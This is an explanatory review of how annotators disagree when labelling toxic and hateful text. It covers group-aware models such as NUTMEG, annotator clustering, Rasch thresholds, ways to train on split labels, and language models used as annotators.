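Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens designed *NUTMEG* to relax the assumption of a single truth. Their model needs to know which group each annotator belongs to, and describes the labels as the result of four steps:

1. Every comment has a true label for each group. Before seeing the data, the model treats all labels as equally likely.
2. Each time annotators label a comment, they spam with probability 1 − θ, where θ is the annotator's competence.
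3. Annotators who are not spamming give the true label of their own group.
4. Annotators who are spamming pick a label according to their personal habits.

A program then searches for the competences, habits and group labels that best fit the data. In the religious example, it can give each of the 20 disputed comments two true labels, "toxic" for the believers and "harmless" for the other annotators, and rate all ten annotators as fully competent.

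To test the model, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of random answering from 0 to 25%. Each item kept five labels, for a total of 2,500, or an average of 16.7 per annotator. The paper reports this average but also says, inconsistently, that every annotator labeled more than 20 items.

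The model recovered most of the true labels for both groups. Majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two related models did well for the majority but became less accurate for the minority as the groups disagreed more often. This was unavoidable because these methods assign only one label per item. If the groups disagree on 30% of items, a method that always gives the majority's label must be wrong about the minority's label on that 30%.

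The estimates of competence are more informative, because they show whether a model rates dissenting annotators as careless. The correlation between estimated and true competence averaged 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE. Squaring these correlations shows that NUTMEG's estimates accounted for about two thirds of the variation in competence, and MACE's for about one third. A team relying on MACE could therefore dismiss good annotators who belong to a minority.

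Ivey and colleagues simulated their data by nearly the same process that NUTMEG assumes, with known groups whose members always agree unless they are spamming. The simulation is good evidence that NUTMEG can recover such groups, but it doesn't show that real annotators form them. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between groups when it was rare, as it probably is in most datasets, so a small estimated difference may be due entirely to random answering.

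Estimating a small group's views takes many labels per item. With five labels per item and a minority that makes up 20% of annotators, about a third of items get no minority label and two fifths get only one. If an item has none, the program estimates the minority's answer from other items on which the majority gave the same answer. If it has one, the program can use that annotator's record on other items to estimate whether the label is a mistake.

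In a further simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and annotators answered at random 10% of the time. When the minority made up 30% of the pool, reaching 92% accuracy took five labels per item. When it made up 10%, that took more than 15. On average, the minority supplied about 1.5 labels per item in the first case and more than 1.5 in the second, so the number of labels from the group seems to matter more than the total. Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of just collecting more labels.

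The 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because anyone who knew the majority's view and assumed that the minority shared it would be right on 80% of the items. If all the model's errors fell on the other 20%, where the groups disagree, it would be wrong on two in five of them.

### Politeness and offensiveness

Ivey and colleagues then used real ratings from POPQUORN, which covers politeness as well as offensiveness. They reduced its five-point scale to two labels, counting 3 and above as positive, and ran NUTMEG separately for groups defined by gender, age, race and education. They trained classifiers on the resulting labels, with a separate output for each group, and compared the predictions with labels from annotators held out of training.

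For politeness, these classifiers predicted each group's mix of labels better than classifiers trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on every annotator's separate labels. The classifiers trained on majority votes and MACE's labels had only one output for all groups, which may explain some of their disadvantage. Repeating the experiment with annotators assigned to groups at random would show how much of the gain depends on the real groups.

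No method did significantly better than another on offensiveness, and Ivey and colleagues conclude that offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN don't vary systematically between groups. That fits Maurer and colleagues' analysis of the same data, in which no trait had an effect by itself. But the age difference Maurer and colleagues found depended on hateful words, and it could easily disappear in a score averaged over all comments.

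Gender, age, race and education may also be the wrong traits for grouping annotators. Ivey and colleagues read the comments and found that some annotators probably objected to vulgar words in an encouraging message, while others excused an unkind message because it implied sarcasm. People who tolerate swearing could form a real group that cuts across all four traits. NUTMEG would then treat many of their sincere labels as spam, its term for any label that differs from that of the annotator's assigned group.

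The experiment also cannot rule out a lack of data as the reason for its result, because the researchers had to divide POPQUORN's 262 annotators for offensiveness between training and testing before splitting them into groups. The result is reasonable evidence that the four traits add little to predictions of offensiveness for a dataset of this size, but much weaker evidence that annotators have no shared standards.

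### Groups inferred from labels

If the relevant trait is unknown, researchers can look for latent groups, sets of annotators who label alike. *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2020) tried every division of the annotators into two groups and kept the one with the highest average P-index.

Their results are a reason for caution. If the procedure had found camps, agreement should have been clearly higher within each group than among all annotators.

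| Dataset | All annotators | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Racism | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Homophobia | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

For sexism and racism, the average of the two groups is almost the same as the overall figure, and for homophobia it is only slightly higher, so even the best available division barely separated people who disagreed.

An exhaustive search also becomes impossible for large panels. Six annotators can form two groups in 31 ways, and that number roughly doubles with each additional person. *Mining Annotator Perspectives from Hate Speech Corpora* (Fell, Akhtar and Basile, 2021) therefore used a clustering algorithm to group similar annotators. Akhtar's doctoral thesis, *Perspective-aware Models for Hate Speech Detection towards Vulnerable Communities*, describes how this works. The method clusters annotators twice, first by how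 often their labels agree and then by which words go with their "hate speech" labels. It excludes annotators whose cluster changes.

The method worked best on 1,120 tweets about Brexit, labeled by three Muslim migrants and three people in a control group. Clustering the annotators by their labels alone recovered the two groups exactly. Agreement on hate speech ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 for pairs from the same group and from 0.20 to 0.28 for pairs from different groups. Clustering by words put one member of the control group with the migrants. The words most typical of the migrants' "hate speech" labels concerned Muslims, invasion and terrorism, while those typical of the control group's seemed mostly noise.

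The six people did not form the same camps on every question. When they judged whether the tweets contained stereotypes, one member of the control group agreed more with each of the three migrants (0.41 to 0.43) than with the other two control members (0.37 and 0.23). A latent group is therefore specific to a question and set of comments, and may not be a lasting division between people.

### Checking that the groups are real

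A clustering program that has to produce two groups will do so even if all the annotators label at random. Fell and colleagues chose two clusters after inspecting plots of the annotators, partly because two groups suited their interest in polarization. On a set of Italian tweets, they divided 14 annotators into two groups of seven. Agreement was 0.23 among all 14 annotators, 0.42 in the first group and 0.03 in the second, so the second group's members had almost nothing in common except that they didn't fit the first group.

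In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) base the number of annotator clusters on the smallest number of annotators per item, and prefer an odd number to avoid ties. They divided 11 annotators of Nigerian Pidgin texts into three clusters because each text had at least three labels. This is practical for training classifiers, but it is not evidence that the annotators hold three different views.

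The P-index is also biased towards very small groups, because one person always agrees with themselves. If four people label comments by flipping coins, no camps exist, yet the average P-index is 0.31 when the people are split into two pairs and 0.46 when one person is separated from the other three. Akhtar and colleagues report agreement within both groups for every dataset, so they must have avoided one-person groups. In the later clustering of the sexism and racism data, however, one of the two clusters has a single member, the combined vote of several experts.

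Missing labels can create groups too. In one English dataset that Fell and colleagues used, each of the 111 annotators labeled only about 3% of the tweets. The method treated missing labels as "not hate speech" when comparing the words that mattered to each annotator, so annotators might look alike because they had received similar tweets.

In *Hierarchical Clustering of Label-based Annotator Representations for Mining Perspectives*, Lo and Basile show that the groups found among annotators can depend heavily on how the annotators are compared. They clustered 74 people who had labeled posts as ironic or not. One method of comparison produced five clusters of 10 to 19 people, and the other produced four clusters of 5 to 28. The clusters had almost no relation to gender, age or nationality, except for a weak link between nationality and the second set. That link may reflect shared opinions,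 but the second method also encoded missing labels, so it could have grouped people because they labeled the same posts.

The most useful check is to form the groups from half of the comments and measure agreement on the other half. If the groups are real, their members should still agree more with one another than with outsiders. A researcher can also simulate annotators who have the same individual strictness and missing labels as the real ones but no underlying groups, then cluster them the same way. Real groups should be clearly more cohesive than those found in the simulated data. A different clustering algorithm should also produce similar groups.

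Outside information is valuable because the clustering program did not use it. In the Brexit data, the clusters matched the annotators' backgrounds, which is the best evidence here that clustering can find a real division. With only six annotators, though, a random choice among the 31 possible divisions would be right about 3% of the time.

### Different thresholds on the same scale

Even a real group may not hold opposed values, because its members might simply need less provocation before calling a comment hateful. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, model such differences directly. For a single yes-or-no question, their model reduces to

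log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − α

Here p is the probability that an annotator says yes, θ is how hateful the comment is, and α is the annotator's threshold. Kennedy and colleagues call α "severity", but an annotator with a high α flags fewer comments. The full model also allows for the difficulty of each question and for answer scales with more than two points.

Kennedy and colleagues asked 11,143 crowd workers ten questions about each comment, ranging from disrespect to genocide. Each worker rated 26 comments, including six from a shared reference set. The shared comments allow comparisons between workers who otherwise rated different material, so the model can distinguish a worker with a low threshold for judging comments hateful from one who happened to receive hateful comments. The thresholds were estimated with a reliability of 94%, so most of the measured differences between workers were not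 due to chance.

The table shows what the simple formula implies for two equal groups of annotators with thresholds of −2 and 2.

| Comment | Low threshold: share saying yes | High threshold: share saying yes | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (θ = −5) | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Borderline (θ = 0) | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Severe (θ = 5) | 99.9% | 95% | 98% |

The borderline comment divides the panel evenly, although everyone ranks the three comments in the same order. Repeating the task wouldn't reveal this shared ranking, because most people would give the same answers again, just as they would if the groups had opposed values. A yes-or-no vote can also split evenly without two groups. If annotators' thresholds are spread evenly around zero, half of them will fall below the borderline comment.

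Kennedy and colleagues don't consider agreement between annotators essential. Two people with very different thresholds should give different answers about the same comment, and the model depends on each of them applying their own threshold consistently.

### Telling thresholds from opposed values

Annotators with opposed values rank comments differently. For example, one annotator might flag an insult to Democrats but not a similar insult to Republicans, while another does the reverse. If both answer consistently, different thresholds cannot explain this, because each ranks a different comment as worse. Mistakes can occasionally produce the same pattern, so a researcher would need to see it across many comments.

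In the Brexit data, the migrants and the control group took unanimously opposite sides on whether 62 tweets were hate speech. Akhtar reports that the migrants flagged all 62, as well as 49 of the 50 tweets on which the groups split this way over offensiveness. A difference in thresholds explains such one-sided splits much better than opposed rankings do. The splits on stereotypes were more balanced, with seven tweets flagged only by the migrants and five only by the control group, which one threshold per group can't easily explain.

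The large English dataset contains another likely threshold difference. Its annotators labelled each tweet "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". Fell and colleagues found two clusters of annotators. One labelled 4.1% of tweets "hate speech" and 77.2% "offensive", while the other labelled 15.4% "hate speech" and 65.6% "offensive". Each cluster therefore objected to about 81% of tweets. The clusters seem to have agreed on how much was objectionable but drawn the line between offensive and hateful language at different points, although the annotators did not all label the same tweets.

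A single threshold per person is still too simple, because a person's threshold can depend on whom a comment targets. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. The migrants' low threshold in the Brexit data may likewise apply only to comments about Muslims and immigrants, since the tweets were selected using keywords on those subjects. In one unusual case that points this way, two members of the control group flagged a joke about deporting the British politician Anna Soubry, and none of the migrants did.

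Researchers can estimate a separate threshold for each kind of target. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fitted separate Rasch models to comments about eight social groups, giving every annotator eight scores. If one annotator has a low threshold for insults to Muslims and a high one for insults to Christians, and another has the opposite, they can rank particular comments in opposite orders, and their difference in thresholds is then close to a difference in values.

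*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) put the questions written by Kennedy and colleagues to nine language models. The models' combined ranking of comments closely matched the human ranking (correlation 0.916), although all nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. Their thresholds also depended on which group a comment was about. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its general threshold predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A high overall correlation can therefore hide systematic differences on particular subjects.

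The Rasch model can also treat a consistent minority as unreliable, as Dawid and Skene's model does. It assumes that everyone ranks the comments in the same order. Kennedy and colleagues removed workers whose answers suggested poor quality, which they judged partly by how well the workers fitted the model. Workers who answer at random will fit badly, but so will workers who sincerely rank the comments in a different order. Before discarding workers who fit badly, a team should check whether they depart from the common ranking in similar ways.

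## What happens when polarized items are used as ground truth

Few teams model their annotators this closely. Most reduce the votes on each item to one label and train a classifier on the result, including the polarized items. The classifier's behavior gives further evidence about the splits. If the splits were pure noise, an item's text would not help predict them, and a team could delete every split item from its training data without losing anything.

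### Predicting a split from the text

Zhang and Çöltekin tried to predict disagreement from wording alone in three collections: offensive posts from *Social Bias Frames* (about 4 ratings per item), Kennedy's hate speech data (about 11) and Kumar's toxicity data (5). A small language model turned each text into numbers, from which a second program predicted either the variance of the ratings or their whole histogram. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance, which is 1 when both put the items in the same order, was 0.34 to 0.39 for offensiveness, 0.42 to 0.45 for hate speech and 0.29 to 0.31 for toxicity.

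Pure noise would have given correlations near zero. The correlations were highest in the hate speech data, which had the most ratings per item. Sampling error may have lowered them in the other two collections, because variance estimated from only four or five ratings is imprecise, though the collections also differ in content.

The programs also had to predict whether an item's ratings differed at all, and their F1 score on the toxicity data was 0.92. A program that always predicted disagreement would also score 0.92, because about 85% of those items have some disagreement.

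Polarized items were harder to predict. When an item's Opposition Index was close to 1, the predicted value was typically about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest three reasons: such items are rare in the training data, a few deviant ratings can inflate the index, and some causes of polarization, such as annotators' ideology, are not in the text.

Rarity and noise could account for most of the gap. Take the earlier imaginary collection of 1,000 comments, where 900 have an 80% chance of a "toxic" label from each annotator and 100 have a 50% chance. With four annotators per comment, about 138 of the lopsided comments and 38 of the evenly divisive ones would split two to two and get an index of 1. In the whole population, the lopsided comments have an index of only 0.4. A program that predicted every comment's population index exactly would therefore average 0.53 on the comments that split two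 to two.

Causes outside the text, such as annotators' ideology, are a weaker explanation for why splits are hard to predict. A program can learn that jokes about presidents divide people without data on which annotators are Republicans. Ideology makes a split unpredictable mainly when the panels differ, for example when one joke goes to a politically mixed group and the next to five people who vote alike.

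Pavlopoulos and Likas trained a classifier to recognize polarized posts as a separate class, which included any post with an nDFU above 0. Its F1 score for that class was 0.58 on news comments, 0.54 on the posts from Sap's study of annotator attitudes and 0.46 on Wikipedia comments. Labeling every post polarized would have scored about 0.50, 0.60 and 0.69, so the classifier did better only on the news comments.

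More recent language models are still poor at predicting which comments annotators will disagree on. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the dialect labeled each comment as sexist or not, and they split on 34% of the comments. Language models trained on the data ranked a randomly chosen split comment above a randomly chosen unanimous one 58% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple program that counts words did so 59% to 60% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra 54% to 62%.

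With three annotators, nobody could score near 100% at predicting splits from the text, because a comment that 80% of people call sexist still splits the panel 48% of the time. But when annotators saw 96 of the comments a second time, they changed their own label only 6.6% of the time, whereas two different annotators disagreed on about 23% of comments. If the 96 were typical, roughly 70% of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, far more than in the repeated-labeling experiments on English and Slovenian tweets. Some of the consistency may come from annotators remembering their earlier labels. Even so, a split that is hard to predict from the text is not necessarily noise.

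### Training with and without split items

*A New Measure of Polarization in the Annotation of Hate Speech* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2019) describes an early experiment that reduced the influence of the most polarizing tweets on a classifier's training. The classifier's predictions improved on three collections of sexist, racist and homophobic tweets in English and Italian. This suggests that the labels on the polarizing tweets had made the classifier worse, but it doesn't show whether those labels were random or reflected real disagreement, since both can confuse a classifier.

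In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) separated the two possibilities. They made three training sets of 900 tweets each: one with unanimous votes, one with four-to-one votes and one with three-to-two votes. Half the tweets in each set were offensive by majority label. All came from the collection from which Sandri and colleagues later took the tweets they sorted by cause. Leonardelli's team trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on various combinations of these sets, then repeated the training with random labels on the three-to-two tweets.

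| Other tweets in the training data | F1 without three-to-two tweets | F1 with them | F1 with them, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.639 | 0.505 |
| Four-to-one | 0.734 | 0.728 | 0.657 |
| Unanimous | 0.746 | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| Both | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.719 |

The majority labels on closely split tweets were clearly better than coin flips. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that the labels carry a useful signal, but a classifier could be learning nothing from the tweets that truly divide the public evenly. Many three-to-two votes occur by chance on tweets that most people would label the same way. When 80% of people would call a tweet offensive, a three-to-two vote still favors "offensive" four times out of five, and a classifier can learn from that.

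Adding the split tweets nevertheless lowered the score every time, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Deleting them therefore did not hurt the score, as the noise explanation predicts, even though their labels were not noise. The test compared the classifier with majority labels, so learning that people disagree about a tweet did not improve the score.

Deleting split items from the test data hides how much worse classifiers do on them. In a study by Leonardelli and colleagues, the classifier trained on the clearer tweets scored 0.860 on unanimous test tweets, 0.768 on four-to-one tweets and 0.574 on three-to-two tweets. They also had crowd workers relabel 1,173 tweets from OffensEval, a 2020 competition in which most systems had scored above 0.90. The systems averaged 0.915 on the unanimous tweets and 0.656 on the three-to-two tweets, but only 9.6% of the relabeled tweets were three-to-two, so the systems'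 high scores depended partly on how few hard cases there were.

Pavlopoulos and Likas kept the polarized posts but gave them their own class. They trained a classifier on three classes, "civil", "toxic" and "polarized", so that it learned the first two only from posts whose ratings had a single peak. At test time it chose only between "civil" and "toxic". They compared it with an ordinary two-class classifier by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

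| Data | Test posts | Two classes | Extra polarized class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap's attitude study | 157 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia comments | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| News comments | 9,999 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The six-point gain comes from a test set with about 36 toxic posts, so classifying a few posts differently could have produced it. On the larger sets the gain was one point. Pavlopoulos and Likas report that the improvements were statistically significant, but they tuned only the three-class method, using separate data. They also mention a simpler two-class method based on nDFU that may do as well. If so, most of the benefit comes from keeping polarized posts out of the ordinary classes, and the third class adds little.

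These experiments used an earlier generation of classifiers, and the gains may not carry over to models that have already learned a lot about insults before training on labeled examples.

### Training on the whole vote

A team can train on all the labels instead of deleting or separating split items. With soft labels, the target is the share of annotators who chose each answer, such as two thirds "hate speech" and one third "offensive". Per-annotator training gives the classifier a separate output for each annotator, trained to predict that person's labels.

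Muhumuza and colleagues compared both methods with majority labels on HateXplain, again using BERT. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of its training posts, and 42.6% of the disputed test posts were on the boundary between "hate speech" and "offensive".

The researchers describe this as a concentration at the boundary where values differ. But if disputes were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, each pair would already account for a third. Their significance test instead compares how often posts with each majority label were disputed: 67.9% for "offensive", 50.5% for "hate speech" and 35.5% for "normal". "Offensive" lies between the other two labels, so it would attract disputes from both sides even if the hate speech boundary were not especially contentious.

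| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Accuracy, hate/offensive boundary | Average confidence when wrong at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80.1% | 57.9% | 59.5% | 0.71 |
| Soft | 80.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 0.65 |
| Per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 0.50 |

Neither alternative improved accuracy on disputed posts, though both lowered the classifier's confidence when it was wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training can't repair the labels and that teams should change the annotation task, for example by replacing the three categories with a graded scale of harm.

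However, the accuracy figures don't reliably show which training method is best. Suppose 60% of people would call a post "hate speech" and 40% "offensive". When three annotators split two to one on it, the majority label is "hate speech" 60% of the time. A classifier that always chose the more popular answer would score 60%, about what these classifiers scored at the boundary. They may have been close to the best possible result on labels that depended on which annotators were assigned. If so, this fits the researchers' view that the labels are unreliable, but it also means no method could have shown much improvement.

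The per-annotator classifier had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, but Muhumuza and colleagues averaged these into one answer, which they acknowledge can hide minority views. They did not test the method on what it does best, predicting how individual annotators label.

Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic study compared majority, soft and per-annotator labels and found that the choice made almost no difference to macro F1. Soft labels usually brought the predicted share of "sexist" votes closer to the real share on split comments, but moved it further away on unanimous ones. The models had apparently shifted towards less extreme predictions on all comments without learning which ones divide people.

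The overall scores also didn't show that the models made opposite mistakes. On the three dialects together, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro F1 of 0.80, and the better of the two trained models had 0.77. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 51% to 59% of comments that only one annotator in three had called sexist, while the trained models missed 31% to 56% of comments that two in three had called sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra's threshold for flagging a comment looks too low, and the trained models' threshold looks too high.

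GPT-5.6 Terra's false alarms often involved religious advice. One comment told a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice, and all three Egyptian annotators considered it not sexist. Of the 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and the trained models did not, a single coder classed 35 as religious advice, and the annotators had been unanimous on 23 of those. The model's instructions included the annotators' definition of sexism, so the disagreement probably comes from how the model applied that definition to a particular community's norms.

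### Scoring a classifier against individuals

When people disagree about a comment, a platform that must keep or remove it will go against somebody's judgment. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, devised a way to count how often. They compare the classifier with each annotator's "primary label", which is the label that person would give most often if they could judge the item afresh many times. For a yes-or-no label, the method has four steps:

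1. Among comments with a similar level of disagreement, find r, the rate at which people contradict their own earlier label.
2. Work out f, the chance that any one label differs from the annotator's primary label. Two labels from one person conflict when exactly one of them is such a slip, so r = 2f(1 − f).
3. Correct the share s of "toxic" labels on each comment to (s − f) / (1 − 2f), keeping the result between 0 and 1.
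4. Draw at least ten labels per comment from the corrected shares, and score the classifier against every one of them.

In the paper's worked example, six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, and people contradict themselves on 29.1% of similar comments. This implies a random slip rate of f = 0.176, and the formula corrects the toxic share from 60% to 65%. The paper reports the result as 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% to discard, which gives almost the same ratio of toxic to non-toxic. Random slips pull the vote share towards 50%, so the correction moves it further from 50%.

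Gordon and colleagues applied the method to Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million comments, which includes about 100,000 repeated labels. A popular classifier had a ROC AUC, the chance that it rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, of 0.973 against the majority labels. Its ROC AUC fell to 0.726 against individuals' primary labels.

Even a hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority would score only 0.734 and would catch only 49% of individual "toxic" judgments, because the majority outvoted the people who made the rest. The same kind of classifier would agree with individuals 91% of the time on naming the object in a picture and 99.7% of the time on choosing the meaning of a word.

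A classifier that outputs scores could exceed the 0.734 that Gordon and colleagues take to be a ceiling, because their imaginary classifier answers only yes or no. Suppose 40% of people object to half the comments and nobody objects to the rest. A classifier that follows the majority labels every comment harmless and has a ROC AUC of 0.5, but scoring each comment by the share of people who object gives 0.81. Gordon and colleagues would reply that a platform must still make one decision per comment, and for that purpose their comparison is fair.

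The correction is also incomplete. In 2,662 cases, the same person had labeled a comment at least three times. For these, the correction closed about 27% of the accuracy gap between scoring with a person's single labels and scoring with their most frequent label. It removes only inconsistency, so if someone consistently misreads the instructions, their labels still count as their opinion.

### Language models as annotators and judges

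Many teams now use language models in place of some or all human annotators. The resulting labels will still show where people disagree only if the models disagree about the same items.

Political texts that divide human annotators also tend to divide language models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, without discussing them, and gave the same written rules to 13 language models and 165 crowd workers. The models disagreed more with one another on texts that had divided the three researchers. Clearer rules increased agreement among people and between people and models, so the shared difficulty seems to lie in ambiguous texts and vague rules. Personal standards probably matter more for insults and slurs, which the study did not cover.

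In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what share of annotators would say yes to each item, using data on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Some of the models had learned to reason by practicing on problems with one checkable answer. On randomly chosen items, these reasoning models came closer to the human vote than comparable ordinary models in 62% of comparisons, but on the most divided items they did so in only 18%. Training a model to find a single right answer may make it worse at recognizing when people will disagree. However, the reasoning models were from the DeepSeek-R1 series, and later ones may differ.

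How the model was asked mattered even more. In 98% of comparisons on the divided items, asking a model directly for the share worked better than collecting ten answers and counting them. Variation among a model's answers is therefore a poor substitute for disagreement between people.

A model can also estimate votes well on average but fail to predict where annotators disagree. When Bazaid and Zubiaga asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three annotators had called a comment sexist, its estimates of the share were off by about 20 percentage points, a slightly smaller error than that of the best trained model. Yet on most of the test sets, it was no better than counting words at picking out the comments that had divided annotators. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites work by Kulmizev and colleagues in which labels from models partly reproduced human disagreement but also had quirks specific to each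 model.

Disputed labels affect the data that developers use to make chatbots safe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), each pair of language models tested gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, a collection of safety judgments. The paper estimates that relabeling the collection with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. This assumes that people disagree at least as much as models do. Earlier studies support that assumption, but nobody relabeled the data to check the estimate.

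Safety researchers often settle such conflicts with another majority vote. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three language models to judge whether a chatbot had refused a request, and treated the majority as the correct label. The paper expected two-to-one votes on ambiguous items and considered the result usable. This is probably true for refusals, because whether a chatbot refused usually has an answer. Majority voting would be much less safe for deciding whether a joke is offensive, since models can share a bias, such as the low thresholds of the nine models that answered Kennedy's questions.

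*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for generated images. The procedure searches for images on which three model raters disagree, sends persistent disagreements to three stronger models and marks any label decided by a two-to-one vote. Later users can find the disputed labels, but the models' votes don't measure how people would split.

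### Choosing what to do with a polarized item

A team with a polarized item has five main options, and each suits some causes of disagreement better than others.

| Option | Causes it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use the majority label | Noise, if annotators slip independently and most answer correctly | On a lasting split, the label depends on who took part |
| Remove the item | Noise or ambiguity that nobody can resolve | The classifier will still meet such items in use |
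| Keep the full distribution | Subjective items, and ambiguous ones that users will also see without context | Slips and misread instructions count as opinions |
| Give each group its own label | Subjective items on which known groups apply different standards | The groups may not differ, or may have too few members |
| Ask an expert to rule | Mislabeled items, and ambiguous ones whose context the expert can recover | Where the rule is silent, the expert's own standard replaces it |

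Removing polarized items is easier to defend in training than in testing. Gordon and colleagues object that removal hides beliefs that users still hold. Pavlopoulos and Likas warn that ignoring polarized items may reinforce existing biases, and suggest recruiting more annotators, perhaps from the affected groups, for topics on which groups differ. A team that removes items from a test set should at least report how many it removed and how the classifier performs on them.

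Separate labels for each annotator group are useful in fewer cases than their popularity suggests. In NUTMEG, training classifiers on such labels improved predictions for politeness but not for offensiveness.

An expert ruling works best when the platform has a written rule, because the expert then only has to decide whether the comment breaks it. Even then, the answer may be uncertain. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, many of the people who checked labels against a rule were unsure. If the question is purely subjective, an expert is no better placed to answer it than anyone else.

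The full distribution of labels preserves the most information, but a platform must still decide when to hide a comment. It might do so when a third of people find the comment toxic, or only when two thirds do. If the dataset contains only majority labels, whoever combined the votes has already set that threshold at one half, usually without knowing what the classifier would be used for.
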